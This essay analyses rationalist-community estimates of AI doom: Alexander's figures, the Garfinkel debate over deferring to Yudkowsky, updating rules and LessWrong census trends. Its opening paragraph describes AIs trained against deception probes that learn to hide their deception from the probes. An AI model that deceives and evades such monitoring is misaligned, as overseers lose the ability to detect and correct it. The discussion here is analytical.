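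In the scenario Alexander considers most likely, researchers build probes that detect when an AI is deceiving them, and developers train AIs against the probes. This sometimes makes the AIs more honest and sometimes just makes them better at hiding. Yudkowsky expects detectors to fail partly because AIs will learn to hide from them. Alexander accepts that some of this will happen but thinks better probes, together with other safety methods and some luck, will be enough in the end. He admits that he may be optimistic because he doesn't understand the methods well enough to see their flaws, and that most of the best alignment researchers are more pessimistic than he is.

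Alexander's 20% leaves out much of what other people call doom. If the first such AIs don't eliminate humanity, he sees a 30% chance that something else permanently limits its future, such as a dictatorship, a war or a partly misaligned AI. That adds 24 points (30% of the remaining 80%), making 44% in total. Christiano's 2023 figures were 22% on the narrow question and 46% on the broad one. Their questions were not identical, so we shouldn't make too much of the match, but it suggests that they disagree far less than the headline figures of 20% and 50% imply.

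It is unclear whether Alexander became more optimistic between 2023 and 2026. He doesn't present the 20% as a revision, and 13 points is a small change for someone who said he went back and forth. He had settled on 20% before he thought an international pause in AI development was realistic. He now gives a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree to a well-designed pause, and multiplying 20% by the remaining 60% would give 12%. He kept the 20% because he thinks pauses are more likely in worlds that were already safer, and because a pause may only postpone the danger. But he concedes that he may also be attached to the number because it is socially convenient, sounding neither too high nor too low.

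This is a reason to be cautious about every estimate in the table. People known for a particular estimate may keep it after their reasons have changed, and then revise it all at once.

In his essay, Alexander takes most of his timelines from AI Futures. When its members disagree, he prefers Lifland's later dates to Kokotajlo's, partly because he finds Lifland's worldview more convincing and partly out of caution. His median date for an AI that could do 90% of knowledge work is 2034. He does not take his P(doom) from Yudkowsky or from Kokotajlo, whose figure is more than three times his own.

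In October 2026 Alexander defended another part of his case in an open letter to the psychologist Steven Pinker. Pinker had objected that people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as a single quantity that can keep growing, whereas any real system is good at some problems and bad at others. Alexander replied that each generation of OpenAI's GPT models has been more intelligent than the last in any ordinary sense of the word, and that Pinker had repeatedly doubted this would continue. In 2022, for example, they had discussed GPT-3's failure to add one trophy to two. Alexander expected larger models to overcome such failures, and GPT-4 added them correctly.

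Alexander added that models' abilities tend to rise together, so those that are better at translation are also better at writing sonnets and forecasting politics. He cited a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in models' scores. He also compared Pinker's objection to a 2017 spoof paper. It argued that machines could never be larger than humans because "large" might mean tall, wide or heavy, even though a cruise ship is larger than a person.

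This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks AI must stop improving at about the human level. Alexander concedes that progress will level off eventually, but says we have no good reason to expect that at any particular point. But the argument leaves open what an AI smarter than humans would want. Yudkowsky could accept all of it, and he still puts the chance of doom above 95% while Alexander puts it at 20%, mostly because they disagree about alignment.

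### Why people shouldn't expect their estimates to rise

Many people who worry about AI expect to worry more as it improves. In a 2023 essay on what he called predictable updating, Carlsmith argued that this is a sign of a mistake in their reasoning. Someone who already expects a more capable AI, and knows it will frighten them, has no reason to wait for it before raising their estimate of doom.

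A person's current probability must equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose your P(doom) is 30% and you think there is an even chance that next year's evidence will move you to 50%. Then you must expect to be at 10% otherwise, because the average of 50% and 10% is 30%. If you instead expect to stay at 30% when the evidence doesn't arrive, the average is 40%, so you should already be at 40%.

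The rule forbids expecting your estimate to rise on average, but you may still think it is more likely to rise than to fall. Someone at 30% could give a 90% chance of rising to 32% and a 10% chance of dropping to 12%, because the weighted average is still 30%. The rule also applies only to a fixed question. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that there was a more than 10% chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade. He could consistently expect to give a higher figure in 2030, because "the next decade" would then run to 2040.

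Rationalists know this rule well because Yudkowsky explained it in the Sequences, and he relies on it again in *AGI Ruin*. He writes that young scientists often take on a hard problem full of optimism, discover that it is much harder than they thought, and end up as cynical veterans. With AI, he argues, they may be dead before they learn the lesson, so they should adopt the veteran's view now.

The advice is sound for someone who expects to become more pessimistic. But a field can also turn out easier than people feared, and Alexander counts the friendliness of language models as one such pleasant surprise. A person who allows only for unknown difficulties will end up too pessimistic.

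One alignment researcher followed the rule in the opposite direction, telling Yudkowsky that *AGI Ruin* had made him think alignment was easier. He had expected a strongly pessimistic post and had already allowed for it in his estimate, so he was relieved to find no serious obstacle he hadn't considered. The rule requires this update, because if a new and convincing obstacle would have raised his estimate of doom, not finding one had to lower it.

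The rule also limits how often large rises should happen. If your P(doom) is 20% and you reason well, the chance that you will ever reach 80% is at most one in four, because any higher chance multiplied by 80% would exceed 20%. Hendrycks's rise from about 20% to above 80% could therefore be a reasonable response to surprising evidence. But we can't judge the community's reasoning by counting how many people made similar jumps, since they were all watching the same AI systems and might well have been surprised together.

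## Should members defer to Yudkowsky about AI risk?

Well-known members disagree so much about AI that a newcomer's P(doom) can depend mostly on whose opinions they count. The estimates from seven people that Scott Alexander gave in March 2023 average about 33%, using 15% for Christiano's range and 90% for Yudkowsky. The average falls to 23% without Yudkowsky and rises to 45% if he counts three times because he has thought about the subject longest. None of these averages is much use as a forecast, because the seven people weren't all answering the same question. But a reader who can't judge the arguments still has to choose how much weight to give Yudkowsky.

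### Garfinkel's case against extra weight

In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, posted on the EA Forum in June 2022, AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel argued that people estimating AI risk shouldn't defer to Yudkowsky more than to anyone else who is smart and has spent a lot of time thinking about it. He still thought people should read Yudkowsky's arguments, and he acknowledged that Yudkowsky wasn't asking anyone to defer. Garfinkel himself put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century in the low to middle single digits, which he called extremely high.

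Garfinkel wrote most of the post after reading "Death With Dignity", because he thought exaggerated estimates of doom could lead funders to neglect other dangers, make members anxious and isolated, and make the community look irrational or even threatening. He worried most about newcomers, who may not know how much the experts disagree.

Garfinkel's evidence is a series of forecasts and arguments from Yudkowsky's career. The earliest concerns nanotechnology, meaning building machines atom by atom. Until at least 1999, Yudkowsky expected it to arrive suddenly and destroy humanity unless superintelligence came first. He guessed it would arrive by 2010. As Garfinkel understands it, this was a large part of the reason for founding the institute that became MIRI. The reasoning was that its staff would have to build a superintelligence quickly because nothing else could control nanotechnological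 weapons.

In 2001 the institute expected its own AI to surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. It also began work on a programming language called Flare, which it promised would let programmers solve problems they could not realistically solve in any other language. As late as 2005 Yudkowsky seems to have believed that a few brilliant people could build AGI from a theory he was developing. Garfinkel sees little sign that this work has been useful to anyone building AI since, though he admits he had only skimmed some of it and hadn't read the rest properly.

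His next example is Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with Robin Hanson about how AI would arrive. Yudkowsky pictured "a brain in a box in a basement", where a small team has a few deep insights, writes a program that can improve itself, and soon has a superintelligence. He gave several reasons to think that insight mattered more than computing power. A person's genome takes up less than a gigabyte, so the design for a brain can't be very long. Humans can do science and chimpanzees can't, although their brains have much the same design, so a small improvement in design can make an enormous difference. And natural selection, a simple process, had produced the human mind without understanding anything.

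Garfinkel doesn't think these reasons were nearly strong enough. A short program may need a vast amount of computation before it can do anything clever, so the size of the genome is little evidence of whether computing power will limit AI. Developers have since built their best systems with huge amounts of computing power and data, as Hanson's side of the debate would suggest. But Hanson also praised Cyc, a project to type common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, which now looks like a dead end.

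Garfinkel also says Yudkowsky suggested that economic output could grow by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week. This is a bit unfair. Hanson had brought up the number, and Yudkowsky answered that it didn't sound right except for the very end of the process, after the AI had nanotechnology. He expected it to take some number of years to bring an AI to the critical point. Garfinkel quotes this answer in a footnote and rightly replies that even ten orders of magnitude with a delay would be an extreme prediction.

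Yudkowsky recalls that his P(doom) was around 50% by the early 2010s. Garfinkel thinks this was too high for the arguments available. They depended heavily on a sudden leap in AI's abilities, and many researchers later came to doubt that there would be one. But an estimate of 50% already allows for a lot of doubt, and someone who sees large gaps in an argument might still settle near it. The example also assumes part of what is in dispute, because a reader who found the early arguments convincing would consider 50% good judgment, or even too low.

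Garfinkel's last technical example is Yudkowsky's use of "coherence arguments". Someone who prefers apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples will pay a little for each swap and end up with the fruit they started with and less money. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences meet a few consistency conditions, which rule out such circles, will act as if it were maximising the expected value of some quantity. In 2016 Yudkowsky opened an introduction to AI risk with an argument of this kind. Rohin Shah has objected that the theorem places almost no limit on what the quantity is. Even a robot that only twitches is maximising something, so the theorem can't by itself show that an AI will pursue goals in a dangerous way. Garfinkel found this objection convincing, but after publishing his post he said that comments from Shah and Oliver Habryka had shown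 him a more charitable reading of Yudkowsky's argument, and that on reflection he might drop the example.

Finally, Garfinkel complains that Yudkowsky writes as though his record were excellent and has never, to Garfinkel's knowledge, publicly taken these mistakes into account. He concludes that the record is mixed at best and that Yudkowsky tends to hold dramatic views with too much confidence. Near-certainty that AI will kill everyone is another such view, so he sees little reason to give it special weight.

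### How well do the examples hold up?

| Example | Date | Yudkowsky's age | Did it turn out wrong? | Had he disowned it by 2022? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology by 2010, with extinction likely | 1999 | about 20 | Yes | Yes |
| His institute builds AGI, probably by 2010 | 2001 | 21 or 22 | Yes | Yes, as part of his early work |
| A small team makes a sudden leap with little computing power | 2008 | 28 or 29 | Yes on computing power so far; the leap is still disputed | Not as far as Garfinkel knew |
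| Early arguments justify about 50% | early 2010s | early thirties | Disputed | Not as far as Garfinkel knew |
| Coherence arguments support the case for AI risk | 2016 | 36 or 37 | Disputed | Not as far as Garfinkel knew |

Yudkowsky's youth excuses his clearest failures but not the others. One commenter thought it absurd to hold the 2001 forecast against someone who was of undergraduate age, especially since it came with the warning that it was "only a guess". The commenter also thought that in 2000 it had been reasonable to expect AGI by 2020, because AI research and computer chips might have advanced faster than they did. These points are fair, since a forecast with a fifteen-year range and a warning is a poor example of overconfidence. His expectation that his own small institute would build AGI first is a better example.

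Other readers compared the nanotechnology forecast to a silly high-school essay, which anyone's enemies could dig up. Garfinkel rejected the comparison, arguing that very few 20-year-olds conclude that a new technology will soon kill everyone, help found an organisation to prevent it and spend years on the work. He also thought the old belief was unusually relevant because it is so similar to Yudkowsky's current one.

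The selection of examples is a bigger problem. Garfinkel acknowledged that he had cherry-picked them and that a full review would make Yudkowsky look better. He later explained that a few years earlier he had read many old papers, blog posts and mailing lists on AI risk, and had come away thinking that a dramatic, overconfident prediction had guided Yudkowsky's work at every stage. He wrote down the cases that came to mind first. He had meant to present them as the main predictions of each period, but realised that he couldn't defend that description and didn't have time for a proper count.

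Without that count, nobody can say how often Yudkowsky is wrong. Five bad calls out of seven would be a dreadful record, but five out of a hundred would be a very good one. The examples show that he can be confidently wrong about a technology he has studied for years, which is enough to refute anyone who treats him as infallible. The narrow claim is harder to establish because it compares him with other people, and Garfinkel didn't examine the forecasts of anyone else who had thought about AI for as long.

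Yudkowsky's track record is hard to assess because he rarely makes forecasts that anyone can score. He has called naming particular years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity" and said he avoids turning his intuitions about timelines into probabilities because the numbers might be worse than the intuitions. He may be right, but people deciding how far to trust him have less evidence as a result.

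At least one forecast since then has favoured Yudkowsky. In late 2021 he and Christiano estimated the chance that an AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky said at least 16%, and Christiano settled on about 8%. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores. Someone who had trusted the two men equally should now favour Yudkowsky by about two to one on this sort of question, because he gave the outcome about twice the probability. But both men had thought it unlikely, and the forecast was about how fast AI would improve at mathematics, so it is weak evidence about whether AI will kill us.

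### What his defenders replied

Yudkowsky had written about his early mistakes before Garfinkel's post appeared. In an imaginary dialogue, which a commenter quoted in reply to Garfinkel, he describes his younger self as "a certain teenaged futurist" who in 1999 predicted superhuman AI in 2020 and a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015. He says that almost nobody in 1999 attached probability distributions to such forecasts, and that it is unreasonable to hold a 19-year-old to standards that came later. He gives his younger self credit for being plainly wrong, because this let him notice the mistake, whereas a more dignified forecaster would have avoided clear error by giving a very wide range. He also refuses to argue that because he got it wrong, nobody else could do better.

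The commenter took this as a straightforward admission of error, and it does weaken Garfinkel's complaint that Yudkowsky never acknowledged his record. But it covers only the forecasts Yudkowsky made when he was very young. He had once expected a different technology to kill everybody, and Garfinkel wanted to know what he had learned from that and now applies when he predicts the same of AI. The answer in the dialogue is that he didn't yet know about cognitive biases or probability distributions. This is less reassuring because the 2008 debate came after he had learned about both.

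Several people objected that Garfinkel had left out Yudkowsky's successes. Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher, called Yudkowsky one of the best few thinkers in the world on a very difficult topic and said that people who work on new problems end up with mixed records. In his view, people with cleaner records have mostly avoided making large claims. He cited the long list of points on which Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky, and effective altruists' shift towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade. That shift is good evidence only to the extent that people changed their minds because of his arguments. If some of them did so out of respect for him, counting their agreement in his favour counts his own opinion twice.

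Another commenter thought that Yudkowsky was the best person in the world to listen to on AI risk from about 2004 to 2014, but later decided that Nick Bostrom had probably been slightly better. The commenter still placed Yudkowsky in the top ten after 2014, but called him overconfident, then and now, and advised people to move towards his estimates without adopting them. For example, they might conclude that humanity is probably doomed, but not that the chance is 99%.

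Garfinkel replied that being an unusually original thinker doesn't make someone's probabilities unusually accurate. The first person to take seriously the idea that COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it did. Pioneers have had longer to think, which is a reason to trust them, but they may also be attached to their theories. Some were early only because they became confident before the evidence justified it. By 2022, Garfinkel added, members already agreed that AI risk was worth taking seriously, and they needed to know whether the risk was 5% or 99%.

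Yudkowsky prefers that people judge the arguments without considering who made them. In "AGI Ruin" he writes that some of his analysis is bound to be mistaken, though not necessarily in a hopeful direction. He wants people who could have written the post's list themselves without prompting, and sees little value in readers who merely agree with it. One of his defenders explained that if everyone relied on Yudkowsky's insights, solving alignment would depend on him alone, and that Yudkowsky expects humanity to die in that case.

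The advice to evaluate 43 technical points for oneself is good for researchers. It is less help to a student choosing a career or a donor with a week to decide, who will defer to somebody whether they mean to or not. Garfinkel wrote for those people, so the advice doesn't answer his argument.

### Can people borrow his ideas without his probabilities?

Ngo and Shah then argued about how deference should work in practice. Ngo thought people should use Yudkowsky to decide which ideas deserve attention and care less about his exact figures. Shah answered that this suits researchers, but that someone dividing up a budget can't ignore the figures.

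If AI is going to kill everyone anyway, preventing a pandemic that could wipe out humanity won't save humanity, so the value of donating to that work depends on the chance that AI won't kill everyone. A P(doom) of 50% halves the value and 95% cuts it to a twentieth, so a donor who adopts the higher figure will think the work a tenth as valuable as a donor who adopts the lower one will. Shah used 99.99%, a number he had heard attributed to Yudkowsky second-hand, which cuts the value to a ten-thousandth. Others thought that Yudkowsky's real figure was nearer 95% and that the more extreme one was his estimate of doom "without miracles", meaning if his own analysis was never too pessimistic.

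Ngo suggested correcting for Yudkowsky's overconfidence, then still giving his views substantial weight. Suppose an organisation is useful only if a few of Yudkowsky's central claims are true. Yudkowsky is 90% confident of them and Ngo 10%, so a donor who trusts Yudkowsky completely will value the organisation nine times as highly as one who trusts Ngo completely. If a donor instead halves Yudkowsky's figure to 45%, gives it 30% of the weight and gives Ngo's figure the rest, the result is about 20% (0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 10%), or twice Ngo's estimate. Ngo thinks a factor of two should rarely decide whether a grant goes ahead in a field as uncertain as AI alignment.

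Ngo would also have the donor treat Yudkowsky's opinions as a package. Someone who uses his P(doom) to justify moving all the pandemic money into AI should also accept his view that most alignment research is useless, which makes the case for moving the money much weaker. Under Ngo's scheme, the donor gives each outlook a share of the resources and imagines advocates for each bargaining over what matters most to them. Yudkowsky's advocate might give up any say over pandemics in return for more influence on how promising new researchers learn about alignment.

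Shah accepted that this was a reasonable way to defer, but pointed out that somebody still has to decide what share of the budget each outlook gets. Raising the share for Yudkowsky's outlook from a tenth to a fifth doubles its money. Garfinkel's question therefore still applies, but to budget shares instead of probabilities.

Ngo made another objection that I find (as Garfinkel's critics generally did not emphasise enough) hard to dismiss.

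Some people state their independent impressions, based on the arguments alone, while others state their all-things-considered views, which also take account of what other people think. Suppose two researchers would both put the chance of AI doom at 90% from the arguments alone, but one lowers this to 40% out of respect for colleagues who disagree. That researcher will look more moderate and better calibrated, but understands AI no better. If everyone then defers to that researcher, they are deferring to someone who was already deferring to others. Nobody in the discussion knew how much Yudkowsky adjusts his public estimates for other people's opinions.

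The reply about missing successes weakens the narrow claim most. To show that Yudkowsky deserves no more weight than his peers, Garfinkel needed to weigh Yudkowsky's errors against his early insights and long experience, and Garfinkel later agreed that he had hardly tried. He said he should have either defended the conclusion properly or presented the post as some evidence about Yudkowsky's reliability. Ngo's proposal also challenges the claim, because Yudkowsky's views, once corrected, might still deserve more weight than a typical researcher's. The admission of early errors does not rebut the later examples.

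Even so, Garfinkel's advice is a sensible starting point. Garfinkel's critics gave good reasons to study Yudkowsky's ideas before most other people's, but even Ngo and the commenter who ranked Yudkowsky so highly thought his probabilities were too extreme. A newcomer who treats Yudkowsky as one of several serious thinkers, and reads him more closely than the rest, would follow most of the advice from both sides.

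### Overconfidence in philosophy

In August 2023, omnizoid, a philosophy blogger and former admirer of Yudkowsky, published a harsher attack titled "Eliezer Yudkowsky Is Frequently, Confidently, Egregiously Wrong". Using examples from philosophy, omnizoid argued that Yudkowsky was so sure of himself on subjects he had misunderstood that people shouldn't trust him so readily on others.

The first example is about zombies, imaginary beings that are physically identical to us but have no conscious experience. The philosopher David Chalmers argues that if such beings are possible, consciousness must be something beyond the physical facts. Yudkowsky ridiculed this argument in the Sequences. He took it to imply that consciousness has no effect on what we do, so philosophers would write books about consciousness even if they had none. Chalmers replied that Yudkowsky was attacking that further claim,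 and that someone can accept the zombie argument and still believe consciousness affects behaviour.

Omnizoid also criticised Yudkowsky's confidence that many animals have no conscious experience, and his decision theory, under which people in some hypothetical cases should choose an option they know will leave them worse off.

Some commenters agreed that Yudkowsky is overconfident but thought omnizoid was wrong about the philosophy. Philosophers still disagree about all of these subjects, so nobody can check Yudkowsky's answers the way they could check a forecast. A reader who thinks consciousness is physical may think he was right about zombies and only careless in describing his opponents' views. That carelessness is more useful evidence, because Chalmers can say with authority what his own argument assumes. If Yudkowsky misdescribes views he rejects, people should be slow to accept his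 account of why other AI researchers are wrong.

By May 2024 omnizoid's post had 47 points on the EA Forum and minus 32 on LessWrong. LessWrong users have upvoted other criticism of Yudkowsky, such as "Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom" from April 2023, which had 110 points there. They may have disliked omnizoid's tone or his philosophy.

### Zack Davis's complaint

Zack M. Davis, a programmer and longtime LessWrong contributor, accuses Yudkowsky of misusing his authority as a teacher of reasoning. He makes this case in a series of long autobiographical essays, mostly published in 2023 and 2024.

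The dispute began in November 2018, when Yudkowsky posted on Twitter about transgender people and language. He wrote that people aren't defending the truth when they insist that a disputed word must keep a particular meaning. Davis thought this contradicted the Sequences, which taught him that some ways of drawing categories are worse than others. In one essay, for example, Yudkowsky says it is a mistake to group dolphins with salmon and trout, because a category should contain things whose similarities help us make predictions.

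Davis spent years trying to get a correction, by private email and in public. In 2020 Yudkowsky published a clarification that partly satisfied him, but a later post about pronouns restarted the dispute. Davis came to believe that Yudkowsky was choosing which true things to say based on what was politically safe. Yudkowsky had written that it can be prudent to voice agreement with the powerful where one really does agree. Davis answered that a person can mislead an audience this way without lying, because the audience hears only the truths that are convenient to say.

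Critics of the essays replied that Yudkowsky had made a narrow point about what counts as lying and had not taken a position on gender. Others thought he was entitled to avoid a damaging argument on a subject far from his work, and that Davis didn't need him to settle the question. If readers shouldn't treat Yudkowsky as an authority, they can disagree with him about words and drop the matter.

This last objection is good, but Davis could answer that many members did treat Yudkowsky as an authority, which gave his remarks their force. Davis's complaint is very weak evidence about whether Yudkowsky's P(doom) is accurate. It is more relevant to people who read meaning into what Yudkowsky leaves out, for example by assuming he would have mentioned any serious evidence against his position.

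### How one opinion can count three times

Deferring to several people is safer than deferring to one, provided they reached their opinions separately. Suppose someone starts with a P(doom) of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and then finds evidence that is four times as likely to exist if doom is coming as if it isn't. Multiplying the odds by this likelihood ratio of 4 gives 4 to 9, or about 31%.

Now suppose they hear about the evidence from three friends who all got it from the same essay. If they mistake the friends for independent sources, they will multiply their odds by 4 three times. The odds become 64 to 9, and their P(doom) rises to about 88%. A fourth friend who got the evidence from that essay would raise it to 97%, close to Yudkowsky's own estimate.

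Real friends usually add a little evidence of their own. If each of the three added evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the combined ratio would be 13.5 (4 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5) and the right estimate would be 60%. Counting the same evidence repeatedly can also make an estimate too low. Evidence against doom with a likelihood ratio of 1/4 should lower a 10% estimate to about 3%, but someone who hears it from three friends and counts it three times will end up below 0.2%.

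Members can mistake repetition for independent evidence in books as well as among friends. Garfinkel describes the arguments in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as developed and slightly altered versions of Yudkowsky's. A reader who finds the same case in the Sequences, in Bostrom and at a meetup does not necessarily have three independent reasons to believe it. The best protection is to ask people why they hold their opinion and what they would have said before hearing anyone else's.

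### Do members actually defer to him?

Garfinkel believed that deference to Yudkowsky was common, both directly and through what he called deference cascades, in which people defer to others who have deferred. His main evidence was the strong reaction to "Death With Dignity", a post in which Yudkowsky gave hardly any new arguments. Garfinkel couldn't imagine it having nearly as much effect under another author's name. He had also heard people cite Yudkowsky's record as a reason for their views, and had even encountered the view that almost nobody else can think clearly about alignment.

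Some people plainly did defer, including the reader who adopted MIRI's expectations after seeing the post. But the stir over the post doesn't by itself show that readers changed their estimates. They may have been upset by the tone or surprised that MIRI's founder seemed to be giving up, and many wrote to disagree. Those who did become more pessimistic may have deferred sensibly, reasoning that someone who had worked on alignment for two decades knew something they didn't.

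Effective altruists may also defer to him less than LessWrong users do. One commenter on Garfinkel's post hadn't read the Sequences and doubted that they mattered much to most effective altruists. The commenter had learned to put probabilities on beliefs from the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock and the economist Bryan Caplan. One person's experience isn't conclusive, but it is a reason not to assume that Yudkowsky is equally influential in both groups.

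An experiment could measure deference fairly cheaply. Researchers could randomly divide survey respondents into groups, showing one group Yudkowsky's estimate and another the same figure attributed to an unnamed researcher, before asking for their own. Both groups need to see the figure because people tend to drift towards any number they have just seen. If the first group gave higher answers, Yudkowsky's name would be responsible. Researchers could do the same with an unfamiliar argument, printed with and without his name, although many LessWrong users would recognise his style.

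Yudkowsky announced his despair in April 2022 and published his main arguments for it in June. Nobody seems to have surveyed members to measure how each affected their estimates. If someone had asked the same few hundred members for their P(doom) in March, May and July, the change from March to May would have given a rough idea of the effect of his opinion, and the change from May to July a rough idea of the effect of his arguments.

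## What do surveys show about the community's estimates over time?

The community's surveys give reasonable evidence that LessWrong users think a global catastrophe this century is more likely than they did in the early 2010s, and that they expect superhuman AI about fifty years sooner. But the surveys don't show when members became more pessimistic, or whether it happened after Yudkowsky announced his despair in April 2022.

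The longest record is the LessWrong census. Scott Alexander ran it in its early years, and a member who writes as Screwtape has run it since the 2022 edition. Both asked for probabilities on many subjects, including aliens, God and whether we live in a computer simulation. The results for 2011, 2014, 2023 and 2024 include a question about catastrophe in general, but no P(doom).

### The question about catastrophe

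In 2011 Alexander asked how likely humanity was to reach 2100 without a catastrophe that killed more than 90% of people. His *2011 Survey Results* reports a mean answer of 67.6% and a median of 80%, which correspond to catastrophe chances of 32.4% and 20%. The table converts every year's answers this way. The "middle half" leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the answers.

| Census | Median chance of catastrophe by 2100 | Middle half of answers | Mean | People who answered |
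|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 20% | 10–50% | 32.4% | up to 1,090 |
| 2014 | 20% | 10–45% | 27.9% | 1,394 |
| 2023 | 35% | 20–70% | 42.4% | 493 |
| 2024 | 30% | 10–65% | 38.7% | 236 |

The 2014 row depends on a guess about what the numbers mean. Alexander's *2014 Survey Results* gives a mean of 72% and a median of 80% for "P Global Catastrophic Risk", but the label is probably misleading, and these are much more likely to be chances of survival, as in 2011. The median and the upper quartile are exactly the same as in 2011, and taking the label literally would mean that members became far more pessimistic in three years and then calmed down again. Alexander also found it weird that people who agreed with MIRI's mission gave lower numbers than others, since one would expect them to be more worried, but lower numbers do show more worry if they are chances of survival.

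Screwtape inherited the problem. In 2023 the question's heading was about catastrophic risk, but its description was about getting to 2100 without a catastrophe. Someone who read only the heading would have given the probability of a catastrophe instead of the probability of avoiding one. For 2024 Screwtape reversed the question and asked how likely humanity was to "NOT make it to 2100 without any catastrophe" on that scale. One respondent asked for the next version to have no negations instead of two.

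When some people read a question backwards, the average moves towards 50%, because someone who means 20% is recorded as 80%. If the true mean was 38.7% in both 2023 and 2024, and one in six people read the question backwards in 2023 but nobody did in 2024, the 2023 mean would have come out at 42.4%, as it does in the table. The confusing heading may therefore explain the whole apparent fall between those years. The fall could also be chance, since two random samples of this size from the same population would quite often differ by almost four points.

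The rise of 11 points between 2014 and 2024 is harder to dismiss. It is about five times the standard error, the typical size of a difference due to chance. Misreading could explain the whole rise only if about a quarter of the 2024 respondents got the question backwards and nobody did in 2014. The double negative probably confused some people, but a quarter seems like a lot.

The average estimate rose between 2014 and 2024 even though the time left for a catastrophe before 2100 fell from 86 years to about 76, which makes the rise slightly more notable. Someone who put the chance at 27.9% in 2014, and thought each year equally dangerous, should have lowered it to about 25% by 2024 just because no catastrophe had happened.

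Estimates did not rise for everyone. A quarter of respondents gave 10% or less in 2011, 2014 and 2024. The most pessimistic quarter gave at least 45% in 2014 and at least 65% in 2024. The community seems to have become more divided, with many members much more worried and a sizeable minority about as calm as before. In 2023 Screwtape also asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, the statement that claims about the imminent end of the world are always exaggerated. At least a quarter of the 407 who answered gave it a 4 or a 5.

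### Different people answered each time

The number of people who take the census has varied widely. It fell from 3,083 in 2016 to about 300 in 2017 and 61 in 2020, when another member ran a short demographic survey. Screwtape's *2022 Survey Results* reports 186 respondents. The total rose to 558 in 2023 and fell to 279 in 2024.

Publicity explains at least some of this. In 2023 Screwtape asked people with their own followings to advertise the census, and about one respondent in six came through Discord, a chat service. In 2024 Screwtape was busy in December and promoted it less. Alexander emails his own survey to his blog's readers, and 5,982 of them completed it that year.

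A census with little publicity will mostly reach people who already look out for it. The share of respondents who said they had taken an earlier census rose from 30.7% in 2023 to 51.7% in 2024. If regulars are more pessimistic than newcomers, this change alone would raise the average estimate of doom.

The average estimate can change even if nobody changes their mind, because the mix of respondents can change. Suppose that returning members always put the chance of catastrophe at 40% on average and newcomers always put it at 20%. Among respondents who said whether they had taken a census before, 166 of 515 (32%) said yes in 2023 and 140 of 259 (54%) said yes in 2024. The overall mean would have risen from about 26% (0.32 × 40% + 0.68 × 20%) to about 31%, and a reader who saw only those averages would conclude that the community had become five points more pessimistic in a year.

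The 40% and 20% are invented, but some evidence suggests a real difference in the same direction. After the 2011 census, a commenter scored 822 respondents' attachment to LessWrong by combining their karma, how much of the Sequences they had read and how long they had been in the community. More attached respondents thought humanity less likely to reach 2100 without a catastrophe, expected the singularity sooner and were more likely to name AI as the greatest danger. The commenter didn't say how large these differences were, so we can't use them to correct later averages.

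The mean estimated chance of catastrophe fell between 2023 and 2024, although the share of returning members rose. If returning members are more pessimistic, then either the change in the sample hid part of a fall in estimates, or confusion over the wording was large enough to lower the mean despite that change. We can't tell which from the published averages.

Returning members don't affect the longer comparison much, because their share of the sample was almost the same in 2014 as in 2024. The sample did change in other ways.

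| Respondents who... | 2014 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| had taken an earlier census | 50.7% | 30.7% | 51.7% |
| had read all or nearly all of the Sequences | 28.4% | 38.2% | 41.1% |
| worked or studied mainly in AI | 2.8% | 15.6% | 15.4% |

The share of AI workers has grown sharply, which could move the average in either direction. People may go into AI because they fear it, or they may be more relaxed about it because they know how often it fails. If both AI workers and devoted readers of the Sequences gave estimates 20 points above everyone else's, the changes in the table would add about five points to the average between 2014 and 2024, or nearly half of the rise. To explain all of it, each group's estimates would have to be more than 40 points above other people's. That would be an enormous gap, so I suspect many individual members did become more worried, but by less than the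 raw averages suggest.

Screwtape could check this because the census has long included an optional code that respondents can reuse, which allows some people's answers to be matched across years. Comparing only people who answered in both 2023 and 2024 would completely remove the effect of newcomers, but it would leave out members who had left. A cruder method is to average returning members and newcomers separately, then combine the two averages in the same proportions each year. In the invented example, keeping returning members at 32% in both years would give 26% both times, correctly showing no change.

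Screwtape ran another census that stayed open into January 2026. The *2025 unofficial LW community census request for comments* (2025) explains that Screwtape copied the 2024 questions and then changed some, including a couple of the probability questions. If the catastrophe question kept its wording, the 2024 and 2025 results should be easier to compare than any pair in the table.

### How much of the worry is about AI?

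The catastrophe question covers all causes, including pandemics and nuclear war, so rising estimates do not necessarily mean rising fear of AI. The question also leaves out disempowerment without mass deaths, which some people count as doom.

In the early censuses, Alexander also asked which disaster was most likely to kill more than 90% of humanity before 2100. In 2011, 17.8% of respondents chose an engineered pandemic, 16.5% chose unfriendly AI and 13.9% chose nuclear war. In 2014 the figures were 20.6%, 16.2% and 15.8%. Only about one respondent in six chose AI in either year, although the site's founder had spent ten years warning about it. Those who chose something else might still have considered AI very dangerous, because the question allowed only one answer, and a person who thought superintelligence was two centuries away had to choose another disaster.

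The later results have no such question, so they can't confirm that AI is behind the higher estimates of catastrophe. If the share who named AI had risen from a sixth to, say, a half, we could be fairly confident that it was. AI is probably the reason anyway, given how much more of LessWrong is now about it.

The 2014 data allow a rough test of whether people who agreed with Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, were more likely to expect disaster. Respondents rated their agreement with MIRI's mission from 1 to 5, and the average was 3.9. Among the 1,359 people who answered both questions, the correlation between that rating and their estimate of the chance of survival was −0.17, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship and 0 would be no linear relationship. People who agreed more with the mission tended to give slightly lower chances of survival, but agreement accounted for only 3% of the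 variation in those estimates.

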